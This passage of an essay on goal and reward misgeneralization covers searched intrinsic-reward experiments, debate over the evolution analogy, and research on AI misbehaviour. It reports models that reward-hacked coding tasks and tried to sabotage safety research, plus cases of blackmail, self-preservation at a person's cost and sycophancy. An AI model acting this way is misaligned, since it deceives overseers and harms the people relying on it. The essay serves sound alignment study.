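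Rewards can also adapt to changes within a lifetime. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the reward began to penalize agents for visiting the currently best object, which made them less committed to it and quicker to adjust. The reward could prepare agents for the swaps because they came on the same schedule in every lifetime. It could not have prepared them in this way for a change that had never happened before.

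### A searched reward on an unseen task

In a preprint, Metoyer tests a selected reward in new conditions more directly. Metoyer published the main tests and the criteria for judging them before the search began. The agents act alone in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. They learn from the task's own reward plus an intrinsic one that works like hunger. Each agent has four needs, which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing something.

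Each need lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. At each step, the needs and the reward change as follows:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(h_t + g - s \odot e_t,\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad V(h) = \sum_{k} w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

- $h_t$ is the list of four needs at step $t$, and the clip keeps each of them between 0 and 1.
- $g$ is how fast each need refills, and $s$ is how much an event relieves it.
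- $e_t$ records which events happened, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item.
- $w_k$ is the weight of need $k$, and $V$ is the agent's total drive.

The agent gets a reward when its drive falls. The search set twelve numbers: four weights, four reliefs and four refill rates. Metoyer tried 120 candidates from an evolutionary search, which draws new candidates near the successful ones, and 120 drawn at random. For each candidate, the program trained new agents on two tasks, three times per task. It scored the candidate by the agents' average success rate over training, so candidates whose agents learned sooner scored higher.

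The reward that won the evolutionary search gives the agent about 0.16 for its first pickup, 0.24 for its first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box it opens. Only the need for new views returns after it is met, so later pickups, drops and openings earn nothing in that episode. This suits the training tasks, both of which involve picking up a key and opening a door.

Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each of five rewards on the two training tasks and on a third that the search had never used. The scores are average success rates over training:

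| Reward added to the task's own | Training task 1 | Training task 2 | Unseen task | Runs that solved the unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| For new views in each episode | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

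On the unseen task, the winner of the evolutionary search clearly beat the three rewards above it in the table, as Metoyer had predicted. On the training tasks, it did not reliably beat the winner of the random search, though this doesn't prove that the two rewards were equally good there. The two had similar results in the selection environment but differed much more on the unseen task, which resembles the problem of rewards that selection cannot distinguish.

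The hand-designed reward did better still, but Metoyer had designed it around the events that mattered in the unseen task. There it responded only to new views, picking up a key, and opening the door that was locked at the start. It was also the only reward whose door-opening need kept refilling. Metoyer suggests that agents with the searched reward may have been rewarded for the first door they opened and then had no incentive to open the locked one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the comparison between 4 and 20 solved runs was not one of the planned tests. On the second training task, where the hand-designed reward responded to general events, it scored far below the searched one.

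### A shortcut the search never included

Metoyer also gave new agents an action that had not been available during the search, which set all their needs to zero without penalty. Before running this test, Metoyer calculated that taking the action at the start of an episode would give the agent an intrinsic reward of 0.64, the most it could collect in a whole episode, and predicted that learning would collapse. On the first training task, the learning score fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no intrinsic reward scored higher, at 0.286, although that result came from a separate set of runs.

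With the reset action available, the agents collected an average intrinsic reward of 0.637 per episode, up from 0.592 without it, while succeeding much less often. This looks like misgeneralization, but the drop in success may have been partly a failure to learn. Late in training, the agents used the action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. An agent that reset its needs once and then solved the task would also have earned more in total. After a reset, picking up the key or opening the door no longer earned any intrinsic reward, so the reward stopped guiding the agent to the goal.

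Metoyer concludes that selection can work only against failures that the selection environment contains, and recommends adding expected shortcuts and more varied tasks to it. This is reasonable, but the experiment never compared a narrow search with a more varied one. A more varied search would also help only if the search space contained a better reward. Some rewards in that space had negative weights large enough to remove the incentive to reset early, but it is unclear whether any of them would have helped agents learn as well.

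Adding variety can also make selection noisier. Metoyer gave the three best candidates from each search ten new runs on each training task:

| Search | Scores during the search | Scores in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

The scores of all three winners of the evolutionary search fell in new runs. A likely reason is the winner's curse: the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores tends to be lucky as well as good. Suppose 120 candidates all have a true score of 0.6, and chance typically moves a measured score by 0.05. The best of the 120 will score about 0.73, then fall back to about 0.6 in new runs. But the winner's curse doesn't explain why the scores of the random search's winners rose. The new runs used different random seeds, which may have been easier or harder. Metoyer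 tested neither explanation.

This problem is worse when the distinguishing condition is rare. If it occurs in 1% of trials and each candidate gets 100 trials, about 37% of candidates will never encounter it. A candidate that pursues the proxy can then win because none of its trials included the condition that would have exposed it. Testing every candidate under the same set of conditions avoids this, but each added condition needs its own training runs.

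Metoyer's evidence also covers only one unseen task, one learning method and one kind of shortcut. The agents had no partners, so the results don't show how a reward for helping would fare.

### What this would require for social rewards

Applying these results to evolved social rewards is an inference, since every experiment in this section used agents acting alone. To test it, a researcher would first need to vary payoffs, group size and partners during selection, and train new agents with each candidate reward in each combination. Metoyer's search took 1,440 training runs for 240 candidates on two tasks. The same search over ten combinations would take 7,200 runs, each training several agents instead of one.

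To select for the worst case, the researcher would look for the reward $r$ that achieves

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{P} \left[\, \max_{r'} J(r', P) - J(r, P) \,\right]$$

where the part in brackets is the loss $L$ from the definition of misgeneralization, here for reward $r$ in conditions $P$. Calculating it requires knowing roughly how well the best reward would do in those conditions, which is where the program that estimated regret went wrong in the game with keys and chests.

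In some cases, a single reward could do well everywhere. Suppose selection acts on a group's total in public-goods games of every size, and all the players share one reward. A player who values each other player's gain as much as their own gets a net reward for contributing of

$$\frac{m}{N} - 1 + (N-1)\frac{m}{N} = m - 1$$

This is positive exactly when contributing raises the group's total, whatever the group's size. Varied selection could favour this reward over weaker forms of concern that work only in small groups.

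If selection acts on each agent's own payoff, and partners vary, there may be no reward that serves fitness with all of them. Suppose agents play in groups of five, where contributions are tripled and split equally. Some agents meet four partners who always withhold, and others meet four who do whatever the agent does. With partners who withhold, contributing earns the agent 0.6 and withholding earns 1. With partners who match, contributing earns 3 and withholding earns 1. An agent that cannot tell these partners apart will earn less than it could have in one of the two cases, whatever its reward.

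| | Loss with partners who withhold | Loss with partners who match |
|---|---|---|
| Always contributes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always withholds | 0 | 2 |

Of these two, contributing has the smaller worst loss, so selection to minimise the worst loss would favour a reward for contributing. But if only one group in ten has matching partners, contributing earns an average of 0.84 and withholding earns 1. Selection on average payoff, which most evolutionary simulations use, would then favour a reward for withholding, and the reward for contributing could disappear from the population.

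The agent could avoid most of the loss by learning which partners it has. If it contributes once and then continues only when the others do, partners who withhold cause it to lose 0.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Selection with varied partners would favour a reward that supports this behaviour, but only if games last long enough and the agent can observe who contributes. More variety would not prevent the loss if the reward received no information about partners.

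### Conditions that nobody included

A researcher can include only the conditions they think of and the conditions that a search can reach from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed distinguishing levels from training altogether, a program that could only repeat earlier levels had no distinguishing levels to repeat. The program that altered levels could still prevent the failure, but only if it could move the cheese away from the corner. In a social game, a program could similarly search for the partners against whom a reward does worst. It would find selfish partners if it could change the partners' policies, but it would not find the effects of a new way to communicate or punish if the game had no such action.

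Keeping several different rewards is another way to prepare for unknown conditions. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, used language models to write and alter reward programs, and kept each program whose own policy was the best in the population at earning its reward. They then froze 15 of the policies from a card-handling world and trained an agent to choose among them for ten goals that had played no part in evolution. After 10,000 practice episodes, the agent won more comparisons than agents using policies from two simpler evolutionary methods, and it outperformed policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. But the world's rules stayed the same, and Bolouri and colleagues transferred policies rather than rewards.

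An agent could also ask for help when its situation looks unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun, using a mentor agent trained on randomly placed coins. Asking for help improved the results, but asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure what to do. The unsure agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.

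The agent seems not to have registered the coin. The researchers trained a program on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. When the program received the game's image, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never without one. When the program received only the agent's internal representation of the image, the agent asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, apparently because the program used ledges as its cue. Because the coin had always been at the end of the level, the agent had no need to learn what it looked like. Agents that evolve among partners who always repay may likewise have no need to notice who repays, and would then have difficulty recognizing the first partner who doesn't.

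## Whether evolution's record is evidence about AI training

Before anyone had produced goal misgeneralization in a trained agent, writers on AI safety already had an example of it in human evolution. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for genetic fitness.
2. It produced minds that want other things and pursue them even at the expense of fitness.
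3. AI training also selects on outcomes, because it keeps the changes that raise a system's score on a training objective.
4. Trained systems may therefore want something other than what the objective measures, and may pursue it when conditions change.

Contraception is the usual example. In ancestral conditions, enjoying sex led to children often enough for selection to favour the enjoyment without giving anyone a wish for descendants. People can now enjoy sex without having children, and many have fewer children than they could raise. Sexual pleasure is a fitness proxy, and contraception creates a distinguishing condition.

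### From an illustration to a forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its usual vocabulary. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition includes a program that plans ahead but excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for a way to do so.

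Training is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective, while outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek red things instead of doors, as the mouse could learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

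Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration, in which evolution corresponds to training, brains to mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children to a possible case of misalignment. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case is enough to show that selection on outcomes can produce minds with other goals, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

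Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives the analogy much more weight. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their descendants can, but still eat for pleasure and have invented condoms. Soares expects AI systems to undergo a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". Their abilities would suddenly extend far beyond the conditions of their training, while the good behaviour they had learned would not.

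His reason is that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, and those lessons make it capable in almost every domain. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the strongest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents their evolution analogy as a warning against expecting that selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and disputes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

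In *A lot of people want kids*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that new technology will widen the gap between human wants and fitness. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the person immune to every illness. They expect that nearly all parents would want it for their children if it proved safe and cheap, which would show that parents care about their children and not about genes. They think an AI that cared about friendliness only in the way people care about fitness would find its own equivalent of contraception, and humans would get nothing they value from it.

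The conclusion that trained systems *may* pursue goals other than their training objective requires only that, in both evolution and training, good results in one set of conditions don't establish what a system will pursue in another. The book's much stronger conclusion also requires that goals stray about as far from the objective in training as they did in evolution.

### What corresponds to what

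Much of the dispute depends on which part of AI training an evolved reward is supposed to resemble. Hubinger and colleagues compare what people want with the goal a trained system has learned. In this comparison, a human life corresponds to the period after training, when the system is in use.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, prefers to compare the genome to the code that a programmer writes to train a system, including its reward function. In this comparison, a human life corresponds to the training, and evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings in the code.

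| Human evolution | Goal mapping | Reward mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Training objective | What the programmers want |
| Evolved reward, such as pleasure in sex | Goal the system has learned | Reward used in training |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the system does in use | Training |
| Contraception | Failure of inner alignment | Failure of outer alignment |

Under the reward mapping, a second gap lies between a person's innate rewards and what the person comes to want. For example, Byrnes doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly activate his brain's reward system. Alex Turner describes this gap by saying that reward is not the optimization target. A learner's goals depend on which rewards it has received and for what, so it doesn't necessarily want reward itself.

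The two mappings suggest different remedies. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get high ratings from users, and it becomes a flatterer. On the goal mapping, the chatbot has learned agreement as a goal because agreement went with high ratings, and it may keep flattering people who plainly dislike flattery. Training it with more varied users could help. On the reward mapping, the chatbot has learned exactly what earns high ratings, and the company's mistake was to use ratings as a stand-in for helpfulness. Adding more users who enjoy flattery would make the problem worse, and the company needs a different reward.

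The mappings also match the two kinds of transfer test. People today inherit old rewards but learn from them in modern conditions, so the spread of contraception resembles a reward transfer test. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were using a finished policy in new levels, which is a policy transfer test. Contraception therefore bears more on whether evolved rewards still serve fitness than on whether a trained system will behave well after training ends.

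*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a third comparison, between AI developers and dog breeders. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Like breeders, developers choose both the conditions and the behaviour they reward. Breeders have produced dogs with a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

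Dogs are a fairly encouraging case of social motives that breeders deliberately selected for. But breeders tested those motives only in animals with a dog's abilities. The essay describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humans with owners who play with them more. Choosing what to reward also doesn't guarantee control over what a system learns to want. The agents that learned to seek red things would be an example.

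### Shaping the learner or shaping the behaviour

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to premise 3, that evolution and training select in relevantly similar ways. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome only sets up a brain's reward circuits and its way of learning. The brain then learns for itself. If it updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of that learning disappears when the person dies. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that produces the behaviour.

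Pope concludes that ancient and modern people are products of separate training runs, not the same people trained in ancient Africa and then moved to a modern city. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose own reward included nothing the developer wanted, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process had, and let it run unsupervised.

Researchers have tried training in two nested loops, but not with an imbalance this large. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with the inner loop almost or entirely removed.

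Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar objection. They compare gradient descent with a person's upbringing, since both act on the connections that determine behaviour. If everyone around a child considers it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably think so too. Upbringing is a closer comparison than evolution, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because people often break rules they learned as children and still believe in.

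Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ in this way, but think the difference makes friendly AI less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, they point out that the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, to build a whole brain. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, but making people care about their friends could have much the same effect. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without making the AI care about anyone.

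If this reply is right, concern for others evolved partly because genomes can hold so little information, and a process that can hold more might produce agents that only act as if they cared. But Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a suspicion and cite no experiment. More direct control over a network should also make it easier to train out pretence wherever it leads to bad behaviour that developers can detect. And if the difference between genomes and parameters matters this much, the human record is a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce, whether good or bad.

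Byrnes's reply is better because it accepts Pope's objection and rebuilds the argument on the reward mapping. He imagines a designer called Ev, who made humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful way of learning and sensible rewards, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa at that time, and it worked. Then she left and came back in 2025.

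Ev, an imagined designer who stands for evolution, would find people playing video games, drinking Coca-Cola and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They still have the rewards she designed, but they have invented things that satisfy those rewards more directly than anything in her tests. Other animals have surprised her too, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived, but humans did so mostly by changing the conditions themselves. Byrnes thinks developers who carefully design a future AI's rewards could be surprised in the same way if the AI can keep learning and inventing.

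With this story, the argument no longer depends on gradient descent resembling natural selection. But Ev never checked on her humans, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. Byrnes considers this difference important, though he doubts that people could keep up with a system that keeps developing new ideas. That is a claim about future AI, and the human record provides little evidence for it.

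Pope and others also dispute Soares's claim that abilities generalize further than good motives. It is often easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Most people, for example, oppose creating a super-plague without knowing how to create one. A system that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things it could not yet do. This would help only if those preferences motivated the system and continued to do so as its understanding changed, which Soares doubts.

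Pope's distinction is slightly less clear for recent language models, because many of them reason at length before they answer. Training therefore adjusts a network that then does a good deal of work on its own within each task. But unlike a newborn, the network begins each task with everything its earlier training taught it.

### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala raises a different objection in his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He disputes premise 1, that selection optimized our ancestors for fitness, because what selection favours changes with the circumstances. For example, some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. Selection can favour these bacteria while their competitors are vulnerable to the toxin, and later favour bacteria that don't use resources to make either. In each case, the fitter bacteria are those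 that leave more descendants, but selection doesn't promote any single trait or goal throughout.

People still have most of the drives that selection favoured, including a liking for sweet food, sex and the company of others. Those drives now have different consequences, but on this view people have not abandoned a goal that evolution gave them.

It is also unclear what would count as fitness in unfamiliar cases such as the children without DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that if fitness meant the number of DNA molecules, an animal could greatly increase its fitness by carrying extra copies of its genome in every cell, with almost no disadvantage. Animals generally don't do this. The essay argues that selection acts on genes in Mendel's sense, as units of inheritance, and not on the molecules. So if the replacement machinery passed on the parents' traits, the treatment might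 not reduce the parents' fitness at all. Byrnes considers the question unanswerable, because Ev could have designed the same humans with either kind of fitness in mind.

A defender of the argument can drop the claim that evolution had a target and keep most of the conclusion. Selection favoured certain behaviour in the conditions that occurred but did not settle what people would do in others. Training does the same, whether or not it is described as having a target. Premise 1 then becomes a weaker claim about which behaviour selection favoured in the past, and the conclusion becomes that training leaves behaviour in new conditions partly undetermined. Much the same problem arises when different rewards served fitness equally well in past conditions, so that selection did not favour one over another.

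Sotala's objection is stronger against the claim that misalignment will be severe. Developers can reward a system for the same thing throughout training, as they did with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which learned from whether it won. Evolution never had such a stable objective, so training might instill its objective more reliably than evolution did. But a stable objective isn't enough, because CoinRun agents were always rewarded for reaching the coin and still learned to run to the end of the level instead.

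### Whether humans have done badly

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), and Katja Grace, in *Have We Really Forsaken Natural Selection?* (2024), dispute premise 2, or at least the impression of failure it gives. As Byrnes summarizes their case, humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Cannell adds that one should judge the result by how the species has done, not by individuals who choose to have no children. He argues that the human population has grown enormously, so evolution produced powerful minds that still serve fitness well.

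Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people only pursue things that used to correlate with fitness. For example, sperm banks pay donors, rather than donors paying for the chance to have more children. Most tyrants could have used their power to have thousands of children but didn't try. Birth rates are falling, and each new technology that gives people more of what they enjoy could further weaken the link between enjoyment and fitness.

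This disagreement comes partly from using different measures. Suppose an ancestral couple had six children, of whom two survived, and could not have done better. A modern couple has two children, who both survive, but could have raised eight. Both couples leave two adult children, so they do equally well by Cannell's measure. But the loss $L$, which is how far a couple falls short of what the best reward for their conditions would achieve, was zero for the ancestral couple and is six children for the modern one. Humans can therefore be very successful even while their evolved rewards misgeneralize badly.

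It also matters whether birth rates stay low. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. If a country averaged 1.5 indefinitely, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the fifth would be less than 20% of the original size. But birth rates have been this low for only a short time, and if the wish for children is partly heritable, selection will favour people who have more of it. Cannell objects to counting future decline, or children without DNA, as evidence, since neither has happened. This is a fair reason to be less confident in the forecast, but it doesn't affect the shortfall in births that already exists.

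For AI, which measure to use depends on what developers need. If many systems each care somewhat about people, the overall result might be acceptable even though no single system is fully aligned, just as the human population grew even though some people had no children. Cannell accepts that the comparison no longer holds if one system takes control, because the outcome would then depend on that system rather than on the average across many. The human record could therefore be reassuring only if no single AI system dominates.

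### Whether the human case adds anything

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has asked whether the human case adds anything to the general argument. If training in some conditions doesn't determine behaviour in others, there is reason for concern regardless of what humans evolved to want. He suspects that the human case would be a more worrying sign for AI if people had cared only about genetic fitness.

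How much the human case should change somebody's mind depends on what they expected before. Suppose one theory holds that training often fails to pass on its objective, and gives a 95% chance that evolved minds would want things other than fitness. A rival theory holds that gradient descent usually succeeds but that evolution would fail, because apes could not even represent fitness, and gives the same outcome a 90% chance. Someone who began with even odds should now give the first theory a probability of

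$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

The human case has barely changed the odds. But if the rival theory is that selection always passes on its objective, and the outcome has a 5% chance under that theory, the same calculation yields 0.95. The human case is therefore strong evidence against that theory but weak evidence against Pope's view.

Evolution's record shows that understanding an objective doesn't automatically make a mind pursue it, since people can understand genetic fitness and still not want it. Small simulated agents cannot show this. CoinRun agents, for example, may miss the coin because they never learned what it was. The essay on selective breeding replies that today's language models acquire concepts such as human welfare during training, while our ancestors evolved their drives long before anyone understood fitness. Training can therefore connect these concepts to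 a model's motives, although the essay grants that doing so reliably in every situation is difficult.

Garfinkel also considers violence, which bears more directly on social motives than contraception does. By high estimates, there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors, so killing was sometimes rewarded and often punished. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and would give up a lot to avoid committing it. The aversion is weaker when the method is unlike any our ancestors had, such as a drone strike, and a few people hardly have it. Garfinkel finds this fairly reassuring and would give it a B−. It is at least evidence that a social motive can partly survive a large change in conditions.

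### What trained language models pursue

Language models first learn to predict human text, then receive further training for tasks and for good behaviour. We can study them directly, without an analogy to evolution, though much of the evidence still bears on the analogy's premises. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the most relevant experiment. They told a model how to get high scores on programming tasks without doing the work, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had not rewarded, including by trying to sabotage AI safety research.

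The cheating fits the reward mapping, because the model learned from a reward that differed from what the developers wanted. The wider misbehaviour supports the conclusion that a trained system may come to pursue things its objective never measured. When the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour went away. Two models can therefore learn the same rewarded behaviour and differ greatly elsewhere. This is direct evidence that training leaves behaviour in new conditions undetermined, which is the version of the argument that does not require a target.

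The researchers deliberately gave the model information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect. The experiment also supports part of Pope's case, because developers could study the failure and find ways to reduce it. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not in tasks where it acted on its own. More varied safety training worked better, which fits the evidence that varied conditions can remove a proxy.

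Behaviour alone does not always show what a system is pursuing. Suppose agents in a programming test spend much of their effort finding out how the scorer works. They might seek this knowledge for its own sake, as a proxy that went with success in training, which would support the conclusion, step 4. But they could also be studying the scorer only to get a higher score, in which case they would be pursuing the training objective itself. Telling these apart would require testing the agents in a situation where understanding the scorer could not improve their score.

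Yudkowsky and Soares list other cases as signs that AI systems have alien drives. These include a model that tried blackmail, models that let a person die in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and that all of them are familiar from humans. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the models to seem friendly.

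The complaint about uneven standards is fair. If a model's friendly words reveal little about its goals because it learned to imitate people, its hostile words may reveal little for the same reason. But the conclusion that trained systems may have goals their developers didn't intend doesn't require those goals to be alien. Blackmail, for example, is a human behavior that the developers were not training for. How human an AI's motives would need to be for it to be safe is a separate question, which Carlsmith discusses in the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*.

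The cases also show a gap in premise 3. A language model learns much of its behaviour by predicting human text, before any training on the results of its actions. Some of its bad behaviour may therefore come from the text rather than from selection on outcomes, and human evolution has no corresponding stage. The cases support a modest conclusion about trained systems, but not the analogy with evolution.

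Barnett and colleagues add that people made language models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them. They also wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch these models plotting to kill everyone. The Anthropic experiment doesn't contradict that, but it shows that training can lead to serious misbehaviour that nobody rewarded. Neither observation shows how a much more capable system would behave.

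### What simulated evolution can contribute

Simulations of evolved social rewards avoid two of the difficulties with the human case. The program calculates fitness, so there is no dispute about whether to count DNA, traits or descendants. Human history has also happened only once, whereas researchers can change a simulation's payoffs, group size or partners and repeat the change as often as they like.

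Researchers could use the same population to test both comparisons between evolution and AI training. In Wang's Cleanup experiment, for instance, they could place agents with learned policies among selfish partners and allow no further learning, which would correspond to a trained system in use. They could also give the evolved reward to new agents that learned among selfish partners from the start, which would correspond to new training with an old reward. If only the learned policies failed, that would support Pope's distinction between the two kinds of failure.

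Simulations could also test the claim that genuine concern evolves because genomes are small. The evolved reward in Cleanup had only 14 parameters. A researcher could repeat the selection with hundreds or thousands of parameters and see whether agents still helped when helping no longer raised their group's score. If the claim is right, agents whose rewards have fewer parameters should help in a wider range of conditions. Good rewards are also harder to find when there are more parameters, so the researcher would need to compare equally fit rewards of each size.

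Simulated evolution is much more like natural evolution than like language model training. Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherit a few reward weights, learn from scratch and lose everything they learned when they die, a process Pope says AI developers don't use. A reward that failed in such a simulation would show that this two-level process can fail, as the human case already does. It would be stronger evidence about AI if developers used a program to search for reward functions and then trained new systems with the best ones.

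The agents are also far too simple to understand what selection favours or to change their own conditions as people have. Adding social life to the simulation would not necessarily make their motives more like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI agents raised in simulated tribes would not turn out like humans, since even rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly produce different results. Kanagawa and Doya's runs give this some support on a small scale, because under identical conditions prey evolved to avoid predators in some runs and to find them rewarding in others.
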